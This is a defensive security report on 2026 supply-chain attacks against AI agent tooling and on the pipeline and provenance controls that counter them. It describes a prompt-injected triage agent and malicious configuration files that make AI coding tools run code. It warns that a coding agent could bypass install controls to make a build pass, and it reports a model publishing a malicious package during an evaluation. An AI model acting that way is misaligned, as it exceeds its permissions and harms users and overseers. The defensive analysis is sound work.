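| LiteLLM | Live from 10:39 for about 40 minutes, so until about 11:20 |
| A responder writing on HackerNoon | Quarantined around 11:25, after roughly 45 minutes |
| Integrity360 | FutureSearch discovers the malware at 11:48 |
| LiteLLM, on who may be affected | Anyone who installed or upgraded between 10:39 and 16:00 |

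The first two times agree closely, and LiteLLM worked with PyPI on the removal, so 40 to 45 minutes is the best estimate. The third time could be when the researchers finished their diagnosis, since a machine can crash well after it installs a package. Some other accounts gave two to three hours without citing a first-hand source. However, 16:00 is the right limit for checking old build records, because LiteLLM and PyPI did not finish deleting the files until then and copies can survive in caches. The community-written scripts that LiteLLM published for this purpose search only up to 12:44 by default.

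ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that LiteLLM is normally downloaded more than 95 million times a month. Many people who received the compromised versions had never chosen LiteLLM, because an agent framework or a tool server installed it for them. The official Docker image was not affected because it pinned its package versions.

LiteLLM replaced its keys and maintainer accounts, paused releases, hired Mandiant and checked its last 20 versions for malware. It deleted about 6,000 old code branches and began rebuilding its pipeline with separate environments for testing, scanning and publishing. These steps protected LiteLLM's next release but could not recover the data the malware had already copied. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive from the March theft and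 linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. The linked companies should have been replacing credentials in March, although a link does not prove that intruders entered their systems.

### TanStack and the companies downstream

TanStack makes JavaScript libraries for web applications. Its software isn't specific to agents, but companies that build agents use it. On 11 May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of its packages, and an outside researcher raised the alarm about 20 minutes later. TanStack's explanation, which The Hacker News (2026) quotes, is that nobody had phished a maintainer or stolen a password. The attacker had left altered files in a build cache that the release job trusted. The job loaded them and, in TanStack's words, "our own CI pipeline stole its own publish token". (CI, or continuous integration, is the automated building and testing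 of code.)

The last step resembles Khan's route into Cline, but TanStack's pipeline already created a short-lived token for each release instead of storing a permanent one, a change Cline made only afterwards. The attacker took the token as it was created. A short-lived token would have stopped the Cline release because it can't be reused later, but it doesn't stop malicious code that is already running in the release job.

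LiteLLM (2026) reports that the same wave compromised more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, including the official Python library of the model provider Mistral AI. LiteLLM avoided the attack because it contacts Mistral's service directly rather than through the library. Mistral said that one developer's device was affected and that it had no evidence of a break-in to its infrastructure. TeamPCP nevertheless offered to sell about 5 GB of what it called Mistral's internal source code for $25,000.

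The malware ran on two OpenAI employees' devices. The Hacker News reports that it copied a limited amount of credential material from the code repositories those employees could reach, and that OpenAI found no effect on user data or production systems. OpenAI isolated the devices, ended the users' sessions, replaced the credentials in those repositories and temporarily restricted its deployment workflows. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its iOS, macOS and Windows applications. An attacker with a stolen certificate could make a fake ChatGPT or Codex application look genuine.

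OpenAI issued new certificates but scheduled the old ones for revocation on 12 June, about a month after the attack. Revoking them at once would have blocked new installations and launches of Mac applications that users had not yet updated, including Codex CLI. The delay was reasonable, but a forged application would still have passed the check until the revocation. OpenAI had already replaced its macOS certificates in April, after a signing workflow downloaded a malicious release of Axios, a popular library for web requests that a North Korean group had compromised.

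SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, relays reports that the attackers used some of the credentials stolen on 11 May to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, a VS Code extension, through its verified publisher account on 18 May. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* reports that the group then gained access to about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories through a malicious VS Code extension on a GitHub employee's device. The dates suggest it was the same extension.

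Microsoft was another victim that month. The attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of its durabletask package on PyPI. On 5 June, according to StepSecurity, which monitors build pipelines, they used the same contributor's account as in May to add malicious configuration files to the package's GitHub repository. The files run code when a developer opens the repository's folder in an AI coding tool. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* names Claude Code and Gemini CLI as examples. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in under two minutes that day. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reports that Microsoft had apparently never replaced the secrets stolen in May.

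### Tensorlake

Tensorlake is a cloud service that runs AI agents and the code they write in isolated environments. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that a malicious change entered Tensorlake's GitHub repository under a maintainer's name on 7 October 2026. Nobody noticed it in the public source code before the repository's release workflow published it a day later in version 0.5.144 of the npm package.

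The malware is a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals a developer's publishing credentials and uses them to infect the developer's other packages. It runs before installation finishes, so it works even if the developer never uses the package. It steals npm, GitHub and cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets, and the settings files of Claude, Cursor and other coding tools, including their lists of tool servers. TeamPCP released the worm's code for free in May, so finding the worm doesn't identify the attacker.

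The law firm Mishcon de Reya's briefing *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) says that researchers detected the compromised Tensorlake release about 11 minutes after publication. The package has about 12,000 downloads a week, or 71 an hour, so at the average rate about 13 people or build systems would have fetched the release before it was detected. Tensorlake removed it and published a clean one. According to the briefing, the product's sandboxes did not help because they confine agents, while the package runs on the developer's own machine or build server, where the valuable credentials are.

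Removing the package does not stop the worm, because it adds files to other repositories on the machine so that it runs again when someone opens them in Claude Code or VS Code. It also leaves a program that repeatedly checks whether the stolen GitHub token still works and can run destructive code if the token stops working. The victim therefore has to isolate the machine and remove that program before revoking the token.

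### LiteLLM again

By October LiteLLM had a much stronger pipeline than in March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists a private repository for releases, short-lived publishing credentials, signed Docker images and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. Attackers still released malware through it. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reproduces the company's timeline, which begins with a mistake in May:

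| Time (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes a settings file containing the master key to its Agent Platform, a tool for running agents. It removes the file and lists the exposed keys for revocation, but never revokes this one |
| 10 October | The attacker enters the platform with the key and takes a GitHub token, then uses it to steal the tokens of two engineers |
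| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the repository's protections and points the release pipeline to "Berri-AI/litellm", a copy of the real "BerriAI/litellm" |
| 11:39 | Malicious version 1.107.0 reaches PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images follow, including the one labelled "latest" |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes the pipeline's records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
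| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

The key worked for 136 days after LiteLLM exposed it. The platform it gave access to held a GitHub token so that agents could submit code changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation and had no limits. A token that could only submit changes to one repository would have given the attacker far less access.

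The attacker was able to publish with two engineers' tokens because LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule that week to issue fixes faster. The change let any two engineers start and approve a release, so the attacker used one token for each step. The old rule might not have stopped the attacker, who also had the owner's token and had already used it to override other protections.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate that the poisoned software was downloaded about 49,000 times. The malware ran every time Python started and looked for the provider keys that LiteLLM routers store in their databases. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, which is information that thieves who resell model access also need.

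LiteLLM withdrew the release and began revoking every token for its internal systems. LiteLLM told users to delete the files by other means before uninstalling the package with pip, Python's installer, because running pip starts Python and therefore the malware. In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with signatures that need no permanent key.

LiteLLM's first explanation was also wrong. On 21 October it said the attacker had probably taken the tokens from logs on an exposed internal server, and news reports repeated this. On 23 October it published the account above and labelled the earlier one inaccurate or incomplete. Anyone investigating a supplier's incident should look for the latest version of the supplier's report.

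### Microsoft's agent-framework

Agent Framework is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents. On 17 November 2026, two malicious versions of its Python package, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, appeared on PyPI under Microsoft's publishing identity. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that three security companies caught them. Both versions also installed the genuine framework, so applications kept working while the malware ran every time Python started.

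The malware copied passwords and keys from settings files and from up to 300 other running programs. It also requested new identity tokens from cloud services, which issue them to build jobs as proof of identity. Nobody has confirmed that any service granted a request. If one did, replacing stored passwords would not cancel the token, so affected teams also need to review what their build systems may request.

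The first version was up for 31 minutes before PyPI quarantined it. The attacker could still publish because PyPI had blocked only the file, and two minutes later uploaded a second version, which was up for about eight minutes.

How the attacker got that access remains unknown. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that researchers suspect someone had obtained an account with publishing rights. 24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти*, a Bulgarian article, says someone misused an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. This is weak evidence because the article's headline seems to confuse the incident with an unrelated attack on a university server. The attacker may plausibly have used a credential left over from the May and June break-ins, but nothing published connects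 those break-ins to the November incident.

Microsoft closed the framework's repository during its investigation. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *AI Writes The Code, Who Controls The Update?* (2026) reports that it reopened on 30 November and that, according to Microsoft, the malicious code was in the published packages, not in the source. Microsoft advised users to rebuild affected environments and replace any credentials they had contained, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026). Reverting to an older version of the package would not be enough.

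### How many people downloaded the bad versions

Public statistics cover the whole project and not each version, as IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* points out, so the number of downloads has to be estimated. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) starts from about 6,900 downloads a day, or 287 an hour, and arrives at around 150. But that matches only the first version:

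287 × 31/60 ≈ 148

Adding the second version's eight minutes gives

287 × (31 + 8)/60 ≈ 187,

or roughly 190. The monthly figure of 192,534 that Help Net Security reports implies a slightly lower rate and a total of about 174.

This method assumes that every download during those minutes fetched the newest version, but many users and build systems ask for an older one. LiteLLM's October release gives some idea of the error. The package has about 23 million downloads a week, and the bad version was on PyPI for 104 minutes, so the same method predicts

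23,000,000/168 × 104/60 ≈ 237,000.

Wiz's figure was 49,000, about a fifth of that. If Microsoft's users behaved like LiteLLM's, the malicious versions were downloaded about 40 times. This correction rests on only one comparison, and downloads also depend on the time of day, so the range from 40 to 190 is more useful than either number alone.

The number of affected machines could be lower or higher than the number of downloads. Security companies and mirror sites download new releases automatically and may account for many downloads of a small package. But a company that downloads a package once into its internal mirror can install it on hundreds of machines.

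### The cases compared

| Case (2026) | Way in | Time live | Reach | Who noticed | What the first containment missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, 17 February | Issue title read by a triage agent, then the build cache | About 8 hours | About 4,000 downloads | A researcher reported the weakness in January | The exposed npm token, because Cline deleted a different one |
| LiteLLM, 24 March | Compromised Trivy scanner in the pipeline | About 40 minutes | More than 95 million downloads a month for the whole package | FutureSearch, after a crash | Credentials already copied from users, which surfaced in August |
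| TanStack, 11 May | Build cache, then a token created for one release | Public alarm after about 20 minutes | Over 170 npm packages in the same wave | An outside researcher | Credentials stolen from users, which opened other publishers' accounts |
| Tensorlake, 8 October | Malicious change under a maintainer's name | Detected after about 11 minutes | About 13 downloads by then, at the average rate | Outside researchers | Files in other repositories and a trap set off by revoking the token |
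| LiteLLM, 21 October | Master key exposed in May | 104 minutes on PyPI, 154 for Docker images | About 49,000 downloads | A researcher at Upwind | The master key itself, which LiteLLM had listed for revocation in May |
| Microsoft agent-framework, 17 November | Unknown | 31 minutes, then 8 | About 40 to 190 downloads | Three security companies | The attacker's ability to publish |

Outsiders found the weakness or the bad release in all six cases. Several companies scan new PyPI and npm releases as they appear, which is probably why most of the times in the table are so short. A supplier that distributes agent software through its own website or a private registry may have nobody outside checking its releases. The table includes only attacks that somebody caught, so it can't show how long a less noticeable one would last.

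### Weaknesses that recur

The most common failure is not revoking a compromised credential. Aqua missed some credentials after its first break-in, Cline deleted the wrong one, LiteLLM forgot a key it had already marked as exposed, and Microsoft apparently kept secrets that attackers had used in May. In each case, somebody knew about the problem and had started to fix it. When a supplier reports that it has "rotated credentials", an auditor should ask for a list of the exposed credentials and evidence from the issuing service that each old one no longer works.

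The malware usually runs before anyone uses the package. The Cline and Tensorlake releases ran a command during installation. The Python malware in three of the releases started whenever any Python program ran, including the tools a victim might use to investigate, so reviewing a package after installing it is too late. In July, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious package on PyPI during a misconfigured security evaluation, and that the package ran on 15 systems.

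The third weakness is a release job that shares resources with less trusted jobs. At Cline and TanStack the jobs shared a cache, and at LiteLLM in March they shared the whole environment. An auditor can check which jobs can write to anything the release job later reads. Permanent tokens make this weakness worse because a thief can use them weeks later, as happened to Cline. But TanStack's experience shows that release jobs still need to be kept separate even when permanent tokens have been replaced.

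Attackers also used one victim's credentials to get into the next victim's accounts. The Trivy compromise led to LiteLLM and then to thousands of company domains, and the TanStack compromise led to OpenAI, Mistral and probably GitHub. Fairly good evidence links the spring attacks to a common attacker, since the security company Hunt.io found the same block of internet addresses in the Trivy, LiteLLM and TanStack attacks. That evidence does not cover the autumn attacks. A buyer is therefore exposed to break-ins at its suppliers' suppliers, and may have reason to replace its keys after a break-in at a scanner it has never used.

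Most of these attacks would have worked against any software company, but agents added some new openings. Cline's triage agent let attackers run code through a bug report, and LiteLLM's platform stored a powerful GitHub token so that agents could work unattended.

Agent configuration files also help malware persist, as with the malicious skill that Guo and colleagues described. The Tensorlake worm and the June attack on Microsoft's repositories used configuration files in project folders, so the malware runs on any machine where someone opens the project. After an incident, a team should check these files in every repository that the infected machine could write to, including shared ones, because a colleague who never installed the bad package can still be infected by opening the folder.

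## Securing the pipeline and checking a release

Cline, LiteLLM and TanStack changed their pipelines in similar ways after their break-ins. Most of the changes are cheap, so an auditor can expect a supplier to have made them. Buyers also need their own defences, because an agent platform installs code from hundreds of publishers and nobody can audit them all.

### What the publisher should do

A publisher should start with the jobs that strangers can trigger. GitHub can run a workflow whenever somebody opens a pull request or comments on one. Such a workflow should hold no secrets, have no right to publish, and be unable to write to a cache that the release job reads. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a change in June that made the cache read-only for events outsiders can trigger, which closes the route attackers used against TanStack. Even so, the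 release job should build without a shared cache. This adds a few minutes to each release, and outside contributors lose some automatic previews. The publisher also has to finish making these fixes. Attackers poisoned AsyncAPI's npm packages in July, 58 days after somebody had flagged the weak workflow and while the fix was still waiting for approval, according to Chainguard's *AsyncAPI supply chain compromise* (2026).

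Next, the publisher should pin every third-party build step to a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code. A tag is not enough because it can be redirected, as happened with Trivy's tags. However, a pinned step receives security fixes only when somebody updates its hash. It can also call other steps that the project has not pinned. In March, GitHub (2026) announced a lock file that would record hashes for all of these steps, and planned its general release for about six months later. An auditor should ask whether the project uses it yet.

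The third step is to replace stored publishing tokens with trusted publishing. The publisher tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish. During a release, GitHub gives the job a signed identity token naming both, and the registry exchanges it for a short-lived credential. After switching, the publisher must revoke the old tokens. This step follows the first two because a token created during a job is only as safe as the other code in that job. Robert, a blogger who reviewed npm's changes, notes that trusted publishing works only with the large build platforms, so some maintainers still need tokens and everyone else depends on a few companies.

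The publisher should also restrict which branches can release. In June, attackers used a compromised maintainer's account to push a fake release workflow to short-lived branches of Red Hat repositories. BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that npm accepted more than 30 malicious packages, although the attackers never changed the protected main branch. A project on GitHub can restrict releases by tying its publishing rights to a named environment that accepts only certain branches or tags.

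Fourth, a second person should approve each release. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends allowing the pipeline only to submit a release to a queue, where a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. But the instructions in npm's *Staged publishing* don't require the maintainer to be a different person from the one who submitted it, and one confirmation can cover up to 100 packages. A project that wants two people has to enforce this elsewhere, for example with GitHub's option to stop people approving releases they started. LiteLLM required approval from two engineers in October, and the attacker used a stolen token from each. Approval should therefore require something other than a token, such as a physical security key. Requiring a second person slows releases, and a project with one maintainer can't do it.

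Last, no AI agent that reads text from outsiders should be able to publish, directly or indirectly. Cline's triage agent had no publishing token, only access to a cache. The right to merge changes, edit workflow files or create release tags can be as dangerous as that cache access. An agent that sorts bug reports can run in a job with read-only access and return a label. An ordinary program then checks the label against a fixed list and applies it. GitHub's rules on who may start a workflow, now generally available, can also exclude automated accounts. The drawback is that such an agent can't fix a bug and release the fix overnight.

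### What the buyer should do

The buyer's first job is to list every component, including packages that other packages install. Many victims of the LiteLLM compromise had never chosen to install LiteLLM. Package managers can produce most of the list, but somebody has to add the skills, tool servers, container images and build tools, and keep it current.

The buyer can then pin each item by hash in a lock file and make builds fail if a hash differs. Pinning stops new malicious releases from arriving automatically, but it also stops fixes from doing so, and it gives no protection if the pinned version was already bad.

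Third, the buyer should block installation scripts, which run a package's code before anyone uses it. npm 12, released in July, does this by default. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains how to approve exceptions, such as packages that compile code for the user's machine, some of which will break until they are approved. Earlier versions have a setting that disables scripts, but even with it on, a package fetched from a Git repository could still run code during installation, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026). In Python, the equivalent is to accept only prebuilt packages, since installing from source runs the publisher's code.

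Blocking scripts only protects against code that runs during installation. The AsyncAPI malware ran when a program loaded the package, so blocking scripts did not stop it (Microsoft, 2026). LiteLLM's startup file also avoided the block by running after installation.

The fourth step is to wait some days before taking a new version. The choice of delay needs its own discussion, below.

Larger buyers can run an internal mirror, a private copy of the registry from which all their machines install. The mirror can apply the waiting period to every machine, and its records show who received a bad version. The buyer has to maintain a server for it, and the mirror can keep serving a malicious file after the public registry has deleted it, so somebody must be able to remove files quickly.

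Finally, build machines should connect only to approved addresses, which makes stolen passwords harder to send out. Somebody has to maintain the list, and it will have gaps because malware increasingly uses services that the list has to allow. The malware in the August case described below fetched its tools from GitHub.

All these settings should be kept where the coding agent cannot change them. Otherwise, an agent that tries to install a missing package, as in the example of the failing build, will bypass them if that gets the build to pass.

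### Checking one release

Provenance shows a buyer where a file came from, which blocking and waiting don't. Three projects define how it works. SLSA, an industry specification, defines what a build system must guarantee. in-toto supplies the format for signed statements about how software was made. Sigstore provides the signatures and a public transparency log.

| SLSA build level | What the build system provides | What an attacker can still do |
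|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Anything |
| 1 | A record of how the build ran, possibly unsigned | Forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the record | Interfere with the build from another job, or from inside the build itself |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Put malicious code in the source or in a dependency |

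Suppose a buyer wants version 2.4.0 of an invented npm package, notes-agent. The registry supplies the package *f* and an in-toto statement *S*, which contains the hash *d* of the released file along with details of the build. The check proceeds as follows:

1. The buyer computes *H*(*f*) and compares it with *d*. A match shows that the statement is about this file.
2. The buyer takes the public key *k* from the certificate that came with the statement and checks the signature σ on *S*. Sigstore issued that certificate after the build job proved its identity with a token from GitHub.
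3. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes, from *t*₀ to *t*₁, and the job discards its secret key after signing. The buyer therefore needs evidence that the signature dates from those minutes, and gets it from the time *t* in the transparency log.
4. The buyer compares the identity in the certificate with the expected one: the right repository, workflow file, tag and triggering event.

The buyer accepts the file only if

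*H*(*f*) = *d*, Verify(*k*, σ, *S*) = 1, *t*₀ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₁, and identity = expected identity.

npm's own signature command covers the first three conditions but doesn't know which repository the buyer expects. The fourth needs a policy, which the buyer can write once per package by following the link from the maker's website to its repository.

The buyer also has to look up the build system's SLSA level, because the signature doesn't establish it. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) corrects reports that the malicious TanStack packages had Level 3 provenance. npm's standard provenance reaches only Level 2, and Level 3 forbids the shared cache that the attack depended on. Maintainers of a GitHub project can reach Level 3 by building with a shared workflow that someone else controls, but they then have to trust that person.

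This check is useful against an attacker who steals a token and uploads a file from their own computer, as LiteLLM's attackers did in March, because such a file has no valid record from the project's pipeline. It works only if the project's earlier releases had provenance and the buyer refuses a release without it.

### Ten malicious releases with valid provenance

On 28 August 2026 an attacker published ten malicious versions of @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, a code generator for web applications with about 671,000 downloads a month. All ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

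SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) explains that the project's release workflow started whenever anybody commented "npm publish" on a pull request, without checking who had commented. The workflow then fetched the pull request's code and installed its dependencies in a job that had permission to publish. The attacker stole no password or stored token, because code from a stranger's pull request could request a publishing credential and use it. GitHub had changed its standard checkout step in June to refuse strangers' code in situations like this, but the change didn't protect this workflow, which fetched the code with ordinary Git commands.

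The compromised release would have passed every basic check, even though the pipeline was running an attacker's code. The file matched its signed hash, the signature was genuine, and Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, confirmed that the provenance correctly pointed to GitHub's build service and the project's real release workflow.

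A stricter policy would probably have caught the malicious releases. The project's normal releases started from a new version tag, while the malicious ones started from a comment. Sigstore's certificates include the triggering event and the branch or tag, so a buyer who required a matching tag should have seen a mismatch. Few buyers have such a rule. A crude size check would also have worked, since version 0.5.4 was about 136 times the size of 0.5.3.

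The August case was one of at least five in 2026 in which malicious packages had valid provenance. A different additional check might have caught each release.

| Case (2026) | How the attacker used the real pipeline | Check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May | Poisoned the cache that the release job loaded | An alert when a failed workflow run publishes something |
| Red Hat, June | Pushed a counterfeit workflow to temporary branches | A rule that releases come only from the protected branch |
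| AsyncAPI, July | Stole a bot's token and added malicious code to the source | A rebuild from the source the maintainers had approved |
| keyv, 4 August | Took over a maintainer's GitHub account and pushed to the main branch | A second person's approval of each change |
| openapi-react-query-codegen, 28 August | Commented on a pull request | A rule that releases start from a version tag |

SLSA suggested the TanStack check because both runs that published malicious packages had failed. Chainguard, which sells software it rebuilds from source, reports that it rejected the bad AsyncAPI versions after comparing them with the original project. The keyv release was the hardest to catch. Raj (2026) describes a change on the main branch followed by an ordinary release, so neither a tag rule nor a rebuild would have found anything wrong. SLSA now has separate levels for source code, which record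 whether a project's review rules were in force when someone changed the code.

Provenance is still worth requiring because without the requirement a stolen token is enough to publish a bad release, whereas these attackers had to break into a particular project's pipeline. Provenance also gives investigators a log entry for each bad release. But valid provenance doesn't prove that a release is safe, even if a supplier offers it as proof.

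### Reproducible builds and the xz backdoor

Provenance records which source a release was built from, and rebuilding the release from that source tests whether the record is accurate. If several outsiders do this independently, an attacker who inserts code during the original build would have to compromise all of them to avoid a mismatch. Making a build reproducible takes work, because compilers often write the date, the folder name or an arbitrary file order into their output. The Debian project has been removing such differences from its Linux packages for more than a decade.

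The comparison also depends on starting from the right source, as the xz backdoor showed in 2024. xz is a compression library on most Linux systems. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for over two years, became a maintainer, and released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a backdoor that could let the attacker run commands on servers through SSH, the usual remote login service. The malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the script that activated it during a build was only in the release archive, the packaged source that Linux distributions download.

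Anyone who rebuilt xz from the release archive would therefore have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but xz archives normally contained generated build files that the repository lacked, so the script would have looked ordinary. Generating release archives automatically from the repository solves this problem, because any difference is then suspicious. Distributions can also build directly from the repository.

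Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because SSH logins on a test system took about half a second longer than usual. He reported it on 29 March 2024, 34 days after version 5.6.0 came out. The main stable distributions had not yet adopted the new version.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Independent rebuilds can also agree and all be wrong if everyone uses the same compromised compiler. Ken Thompson described this attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. In his example, an attacker alters a compiler to insert a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program, and to copy both alterations into any new version of itself that it compiles. The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source. Anyone reading that source finds nothing, but each new compiler built with the old one inherits both alterations.

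David A. Wheeler published a test for this in 2005 and a formal proof in 2009. He called it diverse double-compiling. Let *s* be the compiler's source code, *c* the compiler program people actually use, and *T* a second compiler from an unrelated team. The tester compiles *s* twice:

*c*₁ = *T*(*s*), then *c*₂ = *c*₁(*s*).

The files *c*₁ and *c* will differ because *T* translates code in its own way. But *c*₁ does what *s* specifies, so if *c* is clean, the two should produce the same output from the same input. Compiling *s* with a clean *c* reproduces *c*, so compiling *s* with *c*₁ should produce a file, *c*₂, that is identical to *c*, byte for byte. If *c* contains Thompson's trick, *T* should not insert it into *c*₁, so *c*₂ and *c* will differ.

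The test requires that the compiler's output be reproducible and that *T* can compile *s* correctly. *T* may have faults, or even a backdoor, as long as they don't affect this compiler. A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

This test matters for systems such as AEGIS, where a client trusts the service because the client's own rebuild gave the expected hash. The operator of such a system could have at least two parties rebuild it, with compilers obtained through different channels, and publish the results. Most buyers of agent platforms will never need to run the test.

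### Signing model files

Teams that run their own language model also have to check the model, which usually arrives as a folder of very large files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a method for signing models in 2025. The publisher hashes every file in the folder, lists the hashes, and signs the list, using Sigstore or a key of its own. The check fails if any file has been changed, removed or added. The signature has to cover the settings and the accompanying code as well as the weights, because altering any of them can change what the model does. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model at a gigabyte per second takes under two minutes.

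A publisher's signature doesn't reveal a backdoor that the publisher trained into the model. It also doesn't cover the copies that third parties compress to run on smaller machines, which many people download. Some file formats, notably Python's pickle, can run code when a program loads them, so a buyer should prefer a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors. A buyer who finds no signature can still pin the model to one exact revision and record its hashes, which prevents a later substitution.

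### How long to wait before taking a new version

Attackers depend on people who install a release within hours. The August packages were available for about 190 minutes. A team that fetched the newest version once a day, at a random time, would have had about a 13% chance (190 of 1,440 minutes) of getting one. A build server that fetched it every hour would certainly have gotten one. A team that waited just one day before installing a new release would have avoided them.

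Most package managers now support a delay, but the defaults differ:

| Tool | Delay by default |
|---|---|
| npm | None, though the setting has existed since February 2026 |
| pnpm | 24 hours, since April 2026 |
| pip | None, though version 26.1 accepts a delay in days |
| Dependabot, GitHub's update service | 3 days, since July 2026 |
| Renovate, another update service | 3 days for npm packages in its "best practices" settings |

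The Renovate figure comes from *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026). A delay in an update service doesn't stop a developer or an agent from installing the newest version by hand, so the package manager needs a delay too.

There is some evidence that waiting before installing new releases works. In *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, the developer daniakash looked at 21 well-known attacks since 2018 and judged that a seven-day wait would probably have blocked 11 and shortened exposure in two more. It would have done little against slow infiltrations like the one at xz. The sample contains only famous cases, and daniakash says the review is not a controlled study. JFrog, a security company, found that a 14-day wait would have avoided all the hijacked packages in an earlier set.

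Having a wait matters more than its length. Outsiders flagged nearly all the malicious packages in this report within a day, and the malicious versions of Axios lasted about three hours, according to Datadog Security Labs. On that evidence, waiting one day is almost as good as waiting seven. The extra days help when a malicious version appears on a weekend or in a package that fewer people watch, and a week is sensible for machines that hold production credentials.

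The main objection to delaying updates is that it delays urgent fixes too. A team that waited a week to install LiteLLM's fix for the flaw that exposed provider keys would have stayed vulnerable for that week. Dependabot exempts security updates from its delay. Buyers should do the same, but only when an independent vulnerability database lists the flaw, because an attacker can write "urgent security fix" in the notes of a malicious release.

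Waiting also relies on somebody else finding the problem, as Willison acknowledges. Even if everyone waited a week, most discoveries would not be delayed, because security companies scan new releases as they appear. But FutureSearch found the March LiteLLM malware through a crash, and Freund found the xz backdoor through a slow login, and discoveries like these need people who run new versions. An attacker can also write malware that stays inactive until the usual waiting period has passed, so scanners still need to examine the code. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues for inspecting each release instead of delaying all of them, but Sonatype sells that inspection, and there is no reason not to do both.

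### Which control would have stopped which attack

The table shows how the main controls would have affected five attacks as they were carried out. "Delayed" means the control would have slowed the attacker or limited the theft without preventing it.

| Control | LiteLLM, March 2026 (poisoned scanner) | openapi-react-query-codegen, August 2026 (stranger's code in the release job) | keyv, August 2026 (maintainer's account taken over) | AsyncAPI, July 2026 (code runs when loaded) | xz, 2024 (hostile maintainer) |
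|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep strangers' code out of privileged jobs | Missed | Stopped | Missed | Stopped | Missed |
| Pin build steps by hash | Stopped | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Short-lived publishing identity | Delayed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Second person approves each release | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Missed |
| Buyer checks signature and repository | Stopped, if earlier releases had provenance | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
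| Rebuild from the public repository and compare | Stopped | Stopped | Missed | Stopped, according to Chainguard | Delayed |
| Block installation scripts | Missed | Stopped | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
| Wait seven days | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Probably stopped | Missed |
| Limit outbound connections | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed | Missed |

The row on approval is accurate only if the second person rejects releases nobody planned. An approver who confirms everything in the queue won't stop a malicious release, and even a careful one might approve a planned release that an attacker had altered.

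The row on installation scripts depends on a disputed point. Some of the August versions had no ordinary installation script and ran their code through a file that tells npm to compile something. SafeDep reports that this works even with scripts disabled, while GitHub states that npm 12 blocks it. A buyer can check its own setup by installing a harmless test package that contains such a file.

Judging by the table, blocking scripts and waiting before installing new releases are the best choices for a buyer with little time, because both take minutes to set up. Approval by a second person has the best record among controls for publishers. Nothing in the table would reliably have stopped the xz attack. Several other attacks succeeded even though the victims already had some of these controls. AsyncAPI, keyv and the August project, for example, all used short-lived publishing identities, which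 protect against token theft but not against the methods used in those attacks.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on hardware and software sold in the EU, makes some of this compulsory. Its reporting duties started on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. The EU postponed parts of its AI Act this year, so a supplier should check that the December 2027 date still holds.

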